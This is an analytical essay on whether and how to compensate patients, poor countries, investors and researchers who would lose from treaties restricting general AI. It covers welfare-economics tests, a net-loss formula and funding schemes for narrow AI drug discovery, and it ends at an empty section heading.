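# Compensating those who lose from restrictions on general AI

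## What would the restrictions forbid, and who would lose by them?

Some proposals for reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence would stop companies and governments from developing more capable general AI but allow work on narrow AI to continue. Such a set of rules is a narrow-only regime. General AI can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones its makers did not build it for. The chatbots and coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are general in this sense. Narrow AI, or specialist AI, does one task or works in one field. Examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that read chest X-rays.

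Advocates of restricting general AI expect it to outgrow human control, perhaps soon, and think that this could kill everyone. If they are right, the restrictions protect every person alive. But the restrictions might also delay or prevent cures and economic growth that some people were counting on. A forgone benefit is a gain that a person or country would have had without the restrictions, but gets later or not at all. How much anyone forgoes depends on what the rules forbid, which two proposals describe in detail.

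### Aguirre's closed gate

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. His target is the overlap of three properties, and the essay's *Appendixes* give a test for each:

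- Strong autonomy: the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does.
- Strong generality: it performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and has a significant ability to learn new ones, as GPT-4 does.
- Strong intelligence: it matches human experts at the things it does best, as AlphaFold does.

The requirements increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong. Anyone may train a system that is strong in only one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-4, which Aguirre counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert. For a system strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority. Before release, the system must also pass independent audits, and the developer must win approval for a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk of major harm stays below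 a set level. A system strong in all three needs official approval of a safety plan before training starts. Its safety case must guarantee that the risk stays below the set level, and the system must have a kill switch that nobody can remove.

The only outright ban is on models that exceed a cap on computation. Until an international agreement lifts the cap, no model may use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computer) in training, or run at more than 10²⁰ per second. A developer who met the terms for a licence could legally build AGI below the cap, but Aguirre relies on liability to keep most from trying. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* he proposes that developers of systems with all three properties should pay for any harm, even where they were not at fault, and that executives should face criminal penalties in the worst cases. He expects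 companies facing this liability not to build full AGI until they can make it controllable. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim an exemption and face only ordinary liability.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, favours a much lower ceiling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China. Their treaty limits computation. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

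Member states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²², anyone could train freely. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Some models already in circulation exceed it, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.

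The draft lets people go on using existing models, and lets companies go on running services like ChatGPT on monitored chips. A recall would not work, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The draft does forbid substantial improvements to existing models, by requiring any further training to stay below 10²³ operations. It also restricts research into better training methods. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year in recent years, and at that rate any fixed ceiling would soon stop limiting ability. Research for narrow uses is still allowed, and MIRI's *Summary* lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

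### Looser than "narrow only"

A literal narrow-only rule would forbid general AI as such. Neither design goes that far.

| | Literal narrow-only rule | Aguirre | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants already in use | Withdrawn | Stay, with a safety case if strong in two or three properties | Stay, on monitored chips |
| New general models | Forbidden | Allowed below 10²⁷ FLOP, on terms that depend on the three properties | Allowed below 10²⁴ FLOP, with inspectors' approval above 10²² |
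| New narrow models | Allowed | Allowed below 10²⁷ FLOP, mostly on light terms | Same limits as general models, with exceptions for some larger runs |

In the last row the MIRI draft is actually stricter than the literal rule, since a very large narrow model would need special permission.

Compensation depends a good deal on whether the restrictions remove existing assistants, because a loss is the gap between what people would have had without the rule and what they have with it. Removing the assistants would make every user worse off immediately. If they stay, people lose improvements that come late or never, a smaller loss that is much harder to prove.

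Both designs date from 2025, though, and their leniency depends on what AI could do then. Scher and colleagues did not restrict the everyday running of models because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They add that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still promised access to "current, safe AI applications" in the abstract. Models have advanced a great deal since August 2025, and a treaty signed now would have to specify which current applications still count as safe.

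Aguirre's scheme has aged in a similar way. Agents that work through long tasks on their own are now ordinary products, and by his own tests the best of them would probably count as strong in all three properties. Users of those agents would lose a tool they already have, unless the developer could supply the guarantee. With each year that passes without an agreement, more of the loss will probably be of things people already own and use rather than things they hope to have.

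### The losing groups

Patients with diseases that medicine cannot yet treat would lose time, and some would lose their lives. Aguirre acknowledges this in the chapter *Engineering the future*, where he calls slower cures "a real cost". He replies that researchers can do a great deal with good narrow tools, and that if AGI does offer some further benefit, "almost everyone" will still enjoy it after a safe wait. People who die during the wait are the exception, so his argument is stronger for humanity as a whole than for an individual patient. Still, these patients would lose an expected benefit rather than a treatment they already have.

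Poor countries that hoped for fast growth would also lose an expected benefit. A government that had planned on ever better and cheaper general AI to make up for a shortage of doctors and engineers would have to make do with roughly what exists today. Under the MIRI draft, a country that stayed outside the treaty would lose something more tangible, because members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. The draft also considers cutting off its remote access to chips and models.

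States that give up a route to their own advanced AI would lose different things. The United States would surrender its current lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. Most other states have only the prospect of catching up, and they would lose the freedom to try on the day they signed. India or France could not train a medium-sized model without the consent of American and Chinese inspectors, and the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that governs the treaty.

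Workers and consumers who use general assistants would keep roughly what they have now, subject to the doubts above about the newest agents, but would not get the better versions they expected. Many would also gain. Aguirre thinks that far fewer jobs would go entirely to AI agents under the restrictions, though he still expects heavy displacement over some years. A translator or programmer may therefore lose access to better tools but earn more than they would have without the restrictions, which makes it hard to say what compensation would be fair.

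Investors and chip owners would lose on assets they already hold. The share price of an AI company includes profits that investors expect from models not yet built, and a credible ban would wipe out that part of the price. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their plan, which would require owners of more than sixteen H100s or the equivalent to keep them in declared facilities. Owners would keep their title to the chips and could use them remotely, but the treaty body could have chips switched off wherever it could not verify their use. Aguirre expects a large industry to survive on smaller and more specialised systems, with plenty of demand for hardware, so the losses need not be total.

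The restrictions would outlaw part of the current work of a much smaller group, the researchers who know how to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues put the number of such researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. MIRI's summary mentions a precedent for helping them, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

MIRI researchers concede the general point that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and say the halt may need to last for decades. A halt that long would add to the losses of every group above, since patients and finance ministers who can wait five years often cannot wait thirty.

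### Where politics stands in late 2026

No such agreement is in force, and the governments that would have to lead one are not negotiating it. The subject reached the top of the United Nations agenda in September 2026. On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They did not ask for a ban. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, and the signatories insisted that governments act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The United States and China did not sign.

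The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to Borenstein's (2026) Associated Press report, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and asked every country to adopt firmer measures, namely licensing, liability, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

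Within days of Trump's refusal, the US and China nonetheless agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its agenda is modest. On 10 November, before a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out an exchange of testing methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. A wider group that included Finland and some of the largest AI companies pledged on 9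 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*.

These steps resemble the first stages of the path MIRI sketches towards its treaty, in which the two powers set up secure channels and exchange information. They are far from a limit on training. Trump's stated reason for holding back is the American lead, which is one of the things the treaty would take away.

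### Compensation, side payments and benefit sharing

Compensation is money, goods or services that a party receives because a policy left it worse off than in the baseline situation used to measure its loss. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could collect privately owned chips under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which lets it seize property for public purposes if it pays the owner. It is much less clear whether anyone has a similar claim for a benefit that never arrived.

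A side payment is something a party receives for agreeing to a deal, whether or not anyone owes it anything. One proposal would offer reluctant states side payments in the form of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Benefit sharing means efforts to widen international access to the economic and social gains from AI, through shared resources, access to systems, or money. MIRI modelled its preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all its parties. But MIRI's preamble speaks only of seeking "to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, and a country that has little access today would gain nothing from having it preserved.

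The same gift, such as a diagnostic system for rural clinics, could come under any of these headings, but different people would receive money under each. A state that can block the treaty may get a side payment even if it loses nothing, while a patient whose cure comes ten years late has a real loss but no bargaining power.

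## Is anyone owed compensation for a benefit they never had?

Even if a patient's loss from a late cure is real, it doesn't follow that anyone owes the patient compensation. Almost every policy change leaves some people worse off, and governments compensate only a few of them.

### The Kaldor–Hicks test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes their test if the winners could compensate all the losers and still be better off than before. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landowners' incomes. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought it enough to show that the rest of the country could make up the landowners' loss.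 He considered whether it should do so a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

Hicks (1939) explained in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* why the test requires only that compensation be possible. Nearly every reform changes prices, and a change in prices hurts either buyers or sellers. A rule that nobody may lose would therefore block nearly every reform.

The standard objection is that hypothetical compensation helps nobody, because a landowner who loses from a policy never receives the money. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, adds that anyone who calls a policy an improvement when its losers go uncompensated must be weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which the compensation test was meant to avoid. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that the test is best regarded as one of economic efficiency.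 On that reading, a ban on more capable general AI could pass the test and still treat some people very unfairly.

The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a policy increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another, both the policy and its repeal can pass the test. A narrow-only regime is such a policy because it provides more safety and less general AI. Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a policy only if it passes and its repeal fails.

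### Reasons to pay

The simplest argument for actual payment is fairness. Everyone gets the added safety, while a few people bear most of the cost.

Payment also makes a policy more legitimate. Hicks complained that past reforms had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name", though he did not think that losers should always receive compensation. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to count any output lost through the taxes that fund the compensation. Legitimacy matters more than usual for a halt that may last decades, because the losers could vote for its repeal at every election.

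Another reason to compensate people who lose from a policy is to reduce their resistance to it. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor in Toronto, wrote about this in *Dealing with Losers* (2014). An excerpt in Policy Options gives the example of the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, under which Britain paid plantation owners £20 million, almost 40 percent of the government's budget at the time. The Act at first freed only children under six. Other enslaved people became "apprentices", to be freed in 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners had great influence in the House of Lords. The payment helped the law pass, but it went to the people who could block it, and those they had enslaved got none of the money.

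Trebilcock (2015) does not think that losers must always receive the full market value of what they lose. Canadian dairy farmers hold production quotas worth almost $2 million each. *How to take the sting out of policy transitions* suggests phasing out the quotas and paying farmers roughly what they paid for them, which would exclude the recent rise in price. A similar rule for AI shares would exclude much of the profit that early investors expect from models not yet built. It would work less well for someone who bought last month, because the price they paid already included those expected profits.

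The case for relief is probably strongest when losses are large. Graetz (1985), in *Retroactivity Revisited*, argues that the size of a loss should usually decide who gets help when tax law changes, partly because large losses can deter legislators from passing a good law. *Transition Policy for Climate Change Mitigation* (2018) describes the same danger in the move away from fossil fuels, where those who lose may stall new laws or get them reversed.

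### Reasons not to pay

When a government bans a dangerous product, it does not normally pay the manufacturer for lost sales. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow gave the best-known economic defence of this practice in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argues that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other business risk, and that markets generally handle it better than government relief does.

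Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the argument with floods. People who must bear their own flood losses will build less on a flood plain, or will buy insurance at a price that reflects the danger. If they expect the government to cover half of any loss, they ignore that half and build too much. The same reasoning applies to a product that may turn out to be harmful. The prospect of a ban without compensation discourages people from investing in it, and discourages them more when harm is more likely. A promise of compensation removes some of that useful caution.

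In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026). Anyone who has bought AI shares since then could have known that the companies' own leaders took the danger seriously. Full compensation would favour these buyers over people who stayed out because of such warnings, and would encourage investors to take the same risk with the next dangerous technology.

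Some owners might gain from the restrictions. Kaplow notes that when a ban applies only to new producers, existing ones may profit because they no longer face new competition. Both Aguirre's scheme and the MIRI draft would leave many current models on the market, and their owners would face less competition from better ones. Kaplow also thinks gains and losses from a change in the law should be treated similarly, so a government that compensated the losers would have a reason to tax these winners.

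Kaplow later warned against reading the 1986 article too broadly, and attributed some of its bolder statements to "excessive exuberance or carelessness on my part". The argument depends on the assumptions that the new policy is a good one, that people can adjust to the risk beforehand, and that they can insure against it or spread it. Shareholders can spread the risk by owning shares in many kinds of company. A patient with motor neurone disease made no investment that a tougher rule would have discouraged, and cannot buy insurance against a delayed cure. The argument is therefore strong against paying investors but has almost no force against helping patients. Poor countries fall in between, because a promise of compensation might reward a government that had trained too few doctors in the hope that AI would replace them.

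A different objection does apply to patients, which is that they never had a right to the benefit. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that people hurt by foreign competition have borne a cost of taking part in a market economy but have lost nothing they were entitled to keep. Expecting something doesn't create a right to it either. Graetz calls the argument that it does circular, because whether people can reasonably expect protection depends on whether the law usually gives it.

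The comparison with trade is imperfect. A worker whose employer loses customers to a foreign rival suffers from other people's free choices, whereas a ban on general AI would forcibly stop developers from making something that might save the patient. That difference is a reason to examine the patient's claim more closely. But Kaplow observes that theories of corrective justice generally require the injurer to have acted wrongfully. A government that prevents a likely catastrophe has not acted wrongfully.

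Patients have a stronger claim to compensation based on fairness than on any right to the cure. If a policy protects everyone, those who give up the most for it can reasonably ask the others to share the burden. But Kaplow points out that people who call a burden unfair often don't say what it should be measured against.

### The baseline problem

How many people lose from restrictions on general AI depends on what would have happened without them. If general AI would have arrived safely and soon, almost everyone loses, because almost everyone would have had better medicine or a higher income. If it might have killed everyone, far fewer people lose, because the restrictions also give them a better chance of staying alive. A policy whose whole purpose is to reduce that risk should be judged by the second comparison, because the first counts the benefits of general AI and leaves out the danger.

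Today's world is not a safe baseline either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation but also risks death by refusing it.

The baseline also affects how much money a loss is worth. Economists can measure a benefit by the most a person would pay to get it or by the least they would accept to go without it, and the two figures generally differ. The gap could be enormous for a possible cure. A farm labourer with $500 can offer at most $500 for a chance of treatment, but might refuse $50,000 to give up a chance they already had.

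A simple formula brings the danger into the calculation:

**net loss = b − r·v**

Here *b* is the benefit a party forgoes because of the restrictions, *r* is how much that party thinks the restrictions reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *v* is what the party would lose in a catastrophe, including the hoped-for gains from AI. If the result is negative, the party gains from the restrictions.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, consider a patient who has 3 years left. Without the restrictions, general AI would give this patient a 10% chance of 30 more years, so *b* is 3 expected life-years. A catastrophe would take away both the 3 remaining years and the 3 expected ones, so *v* is 6. If the restrictions cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the patient gains 0.3 years from the added safety and has a net loss of 2.7 years.

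A healthy young adult would probably live to see the benefits anyway, and so forgoes only 0.3 expected years of life. They would lose about 50 years in a catastrophe, so the same cut in risk adds 2.5 expected years, for a net gain of 2.2 years.

The results change a great deal with *r*:

| Cut in risk (r) | Patient's net loss, in expected life-years | Young adult's net loss, in expected life-years |
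|---|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 2.9 | −0.2 (a gain) |
| 5 points | 2.7 | −2.2 (a gain) |
| 15 points | 2.1 | −7.2 (a gain) |
| 50 points | 0 | −24.7 (a gain) |
| 95 points | −2.7 (a gain) | −47.2 (a gain) |

The young adult gains if the restrictions cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points, while the patient gains only if they cut it by more than 50. This comparison slightly favours the restrictions because it assumes that the catastrophe would happen immediately. If it happened in five years, the patient would still be alive only if AI had already supplied the cure.

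The result also depends heavily on *b*. Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In the model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it does not kill them, because it would stop ageing. In the formula, *b* is then 1,360 years and *v* is 1,400, so the restrictions leave people worse off unless they cut the risk by more than about 97 percentage points. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 points. Both thresholds are much higher than the young adult's 0.6 points because people in Bostrom's model never get the benefit, while the young adult only gets it late. A halt of several decades would bring the young adult's situation closer to theirs.

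Bostrom's more elaborate models allow launch to be delayed while researchers make the technology safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer when the danger starts out very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom agrees that the best delay differs between people, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. These models count only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations would give more weight to avoiding extinction.

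Nobody knows the true value of *r*. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The restrictions could at most eliminate this risk, and they would probably achieve less because some developers would cheat. With numbers like these, the patient in the example clearly loses and the young adult clearly gains.

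A compensation fund could hardly let claimants choose their own *r*, since anyone could get a larger payment by saying they weren't worried. The government would have to set one figure for everyone. A high figure would leave few people with a net loss to claim for, and a very low one would undermine the government's reason for the restrictions. People close to death are the main exception, because they can lose from the restrictions even when the danger is large enough to justify drastic action.

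### Would a well-informed state lose anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to refuse a ban, and would want to join a treaty and help enforce it.

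If *r* is close to 100 points, Yudkowsky and Soares are right. A catastrophe would destroy the hoped-for benefits of AI and everything else the state has, so *v* is always larger than *b*. But this conclusion follows only for governments that share their estimate of *r*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. If *r* is 5 points, a state loses overall whenever the benefit it gives up is more than a twentieth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Well-informed people disagree about *r*, so a government can understand the argument and still conclude that it would lose from restrictions.

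Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, reach a similar result with a model of two rival states. Each can pause or race to build superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with the value of winning, both do best by pausing. If they consider it less bad, the leader may pause while the state that is behind keeps racing, because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper is meant to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, but it shows this only for states that fear a catastrophe enough.

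The claim is also flawed because a country can want a treaty and still be unwilling to sign it for nothing. A country that could never build superintelligence would hardly reduce the risk by signing. If the great powers stopped anyway, it would get nearly all the safety without giving up anything. It could therefore understand the danger completely and still ask for a side payment, though the amount it got would depend on its bargaining power.

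Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a coalition of frightened great powers could threaten holdouts, with military force as a last resort. Such threats might well secure obedience, but that would not show that the state had lost nothing. A government may sign under threat and still be worse off than without the treaty.

Even a state that gains overall has citizens who lose. If young adults far outnumber dying patients, a gain of 2.2 years for each young adult can outweigh a loss of 2.7 years for each patient in the national total, but the patients are still worse off.

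### Those who die during the wait

Aguirre says "almost everyone" will still enjoy the benefits after a safe wait, but this leaves out those who die first. He adds in *Keep the Future Human* that even the most promising medical advances would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. This is a strong argument for the young adult. But the formula already includes the danger of collapse, and for the patient with 3 years left, avoiding that danger was worth 0.3 years, compared with the 3.0 years forgone by waiting.

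Aguirre rightly emphasises that a rushed launch could be irreversible, but a death during the halt is irreversible too. The longer the halt lasts, the more people die before it ends and are left out of "almost everyone".

Money can buy these people better care or provide for their children. A government could pay every patient with a given disease for the lost chance of a cure, without knowing whom AI would have saved. But a person with 3 years left has little time to spend the money, and some people would not give up a real chance of survival at any price. The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't work for them, because it requires that some payment would leave each loser as well off as before.

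A payment made after death goes to the heirs. It may help the family a great deal, but it cannot compensate the person who died.

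## Can specialist AI be directed at the diseases of the poor?

Governments could compensate people with better medicine, which is closer than money to what general AI had promised. Narrow AI, which would remain legal, might help detect or cure the diseases of the world's poorest people. But hardly anyone makes money from treating those diseases, so someone would have to fund the work.

### Why companies neglect these diseases

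Neglected diseases are mostly infections of poor people in hot countries, such as sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. They cause about 12% of the world's burden of illness but attract barely 1% of medical research (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022, *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*). The gap dates back decades, with at most 2% of the new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 aimed at tropical diseases or tuberculosis (Robertson, Stefanakis and colleagues, 2012, *The Impact of the US Priority Review Voucher on Private-Sector Investment*).

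Companies develop few drugs for the diseases of the poor because the patients cannot pay. Aerts and colleagues cite an estimate that a new drug takes more than ten years and about $2.6 billion to bring to market. Only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. Companies therefore prefer diseases with a large, steady market in rich countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes a further problem with vaccines. Once a company has built its factory, governments press it to lower the price, and a company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none.

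Cheaper discovery does not by itself make drugs for the poor profitable, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 200,000 people a year catch a disease, and each can pay $5 more than the drug costs to make. A company selling the drug to all of them would earn $10 million over ten years. If finding the drug costs $50 million and testing it in people costs $150 million, the company loses $190 million. If AI made discovery free, the company would still lose $140 million.

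AI also makes drugs for rich patients cheaper to find, and those drugs were already profitable. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) therefore predicts that AI drug discovery will keep favouring commercial markets unless funders redirect it. Cheaper discovery does help non-profit funders. At the costs above, a charity with $600 million could develop four drugs with AI instead of three without it.

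### Paying for research in advance

Push funding pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work, usually through grants. Global Health EDCTP3, a European research partnership, is putting more than €10 million into five tuberculosis projects, including AI analysis of X-rays, according to its *From AI-powered X-ray analysis to rapid blood tests* (2026). Grants suit universities and small firms that could not wait years for a reward. But the funder has to pick promising projects while knowing less about them than the applicants do.

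Governments can also give researchers time on publicly owned computers, and a treaty restricting large training runs might make that time easier to spare. Free computing speeds up the search for a drug, but the clinical trials still need separate funding.

Open datasets cost little to share and let many groups work on the same disease. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute added the predicted protein structures of many neglected-disease parasites to their free AlphaFold database. A chemist can use such a structure to choose molecules that might block a parasite's protein. The structure does not show whether the molecule will kill the parasite in a patient or harm the patient. Open data can also help in checking finished products. *Bridging the analog divide* evaluates Genki, a program that reads chest X-rays, and was published with its test data, so a health ministry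 could try a rival program on the same images.

Non-profit developers spend push funding on diseases chosen for their toll. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), the Medicines for Malaria Venture and the TB Alliance raise money from governments and foundations, and work with companies that have laboratories and factories. DNDi developed fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness, with Sanofi. The TB Alliance worked on bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug, with a Johnson & Johnson affiliate and funders including the Gates Foundation and the US aid agency. Health services have since delivered about 800,000 courses in more than 150 countries, according to *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026). If a government wanted narrow AI to reach poor patients quickly, these organisations would probably be the best place to start, because they already know how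 to take a drug through trials without a paying market.

### Rewarding success: the pneumococcal vaccine

Pull funding promises a reward if the research succeeds, so the funder doesn't have to guess which project will win and owes nothing if all of them fail. The simplest kind is a prize, a fixed sum for whoever first meets a published target. But the winner of a prize doesn't have to manufacture anything, so an advance market commitment instead pays for each dose that poor countries take.

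The best-known example began in 2007, when five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme from 2009. A company had to promise to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the fund in proportion to its promise. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million of the 200 million doses that Gavi expected to need every year, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this out as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first fifth of each company's doses.

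Kremer and colleagues explain why the link to capacity matters. If the fund had simply added $3.50 to every dose, a lone supplier with a small factory could have collected all the money by selling its doses over a longer period.

By early 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. On top of the original pledge, Gavi spent $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same years without a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal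 vaccine. But a comparison between two vaccines is weak evidence, and according to Gavi's final evaluation, it is plausible that demand would have been high anyway.

The charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. In MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), its main complaints are:

- A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price.
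- Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. The Serum Institute of India, the first supplier from a developing country, got 5%, and only in 2020.
- Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.
- The scheme did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries learn to make the vaccine.

On price, Kremer and colleagues fairly reply that a vaccine is worth so much more than it costs that overpaying a little does less damage than offering too little and getting no vaccine. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. But they also note that both companies kept selling at $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the beginning.

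Gavi's evaluation found no evidence that its advance market commitment sped up the development of new vaccines. The commitment succeeded mainly in getting companies to make more of a nearly finished product. The economists who invented the idea had wanted to use it for distant targets, such as a malaria vaccine. That use is much closer to what a programme of AI drug discovery would need. Kremer and colleagues still think distant targets could do more good, but they understand why politicians avoid such targets. Companies lobby for products that are almost ready, and a minister who funds a distant one will have left office before it arrives.

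### Rewarding success: the priority review voucher

The United States rewards companies for developing neglected-disease drugs at very little cost to the taxpayer. Since 2007, a company that wins approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for such a drug has received a voucher. The holder can use it to have any other drug reviewed in six months instead of ten, or sell it to another company. Four extra months of sales can be worth a great deal for a popular drug. Known prices for neglected-disease vouchers have mostly been between $100 million and $290 million. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* reports one sold for $160 million in 2025.

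A voucher worth $160 million covers about 6% of the $2.6 billion average cost of a new drug. That may be enough for a non-profit that already has most of the money, but it is unlikely to persuade a large company to start from nothing. According to FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025), voucher prices also fell after Congress created similar vouchers for other purposes, because buyers had more to choose from.

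The evidence suggests that priority review vouchers have a small effect on drug development at best. Aerts and colleagues counted 13,803 clinical trials that began between 2005 and 2019. They compared trials for eligible diseases with trials for ineligible ones such as diabetes, and trials in the American registry, which a company must use to qualify, with trials registered elsewhere. Trials of eligible drugs rose slightly more than the comparison predicted, but by too little to rule out chance. Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, found that drug development had grown for malaria and tuberculosis but not for other diseases on the list. Malaria and tuberculosis also had large non-profit programmes, which could explain the growth. All seven developers interviewed for *Drug Development* (2020), a report by the US government's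 auditor, the GAO, called vouchers a factor in their decisions, but developers profit from the scheme and so have reason to speak well of it.

The best case for the voucher is moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that the non-profit Medicines Development for Global Health brought to approval in 2018. *Drug Review Incentive Pivotal to New Neglected Tropical Disease Treatment*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, credits the voucher with part of that success, though Duke researchers devised the voucher. Even moxidectin was not a new molecule, as vets had used it since the 1990s.

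Many of the other winning drugs were older still. Goh and colleagues examined all 14 neglected-disease vouchers awarded up to 2024 and found that when a drug was already in use in an affected country, American approval often came decades later. Benznidazole, for Chagas disease, went on sale in 1971, and patients in Brazil had been taking it for decades when it earned its voucher in 2017. In such cases the voucher rewarded a company for registering an existing drug in the United States. The company does not have to supply the drug at an affordable price. Goh and colleagues want Congress to add conditions on price and on registration in the countries where the disease occurs, and Aerts and colleagues would exclude drugs that another country has already licensed.

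A reward for AI-discovered drugs could fail in the same way. If it went to any company that used AI somewhere in its research, companies would collect it for drugs they would have developed anyway. A reward per patient treated would be harder to game.

### What narrow AI has done so far

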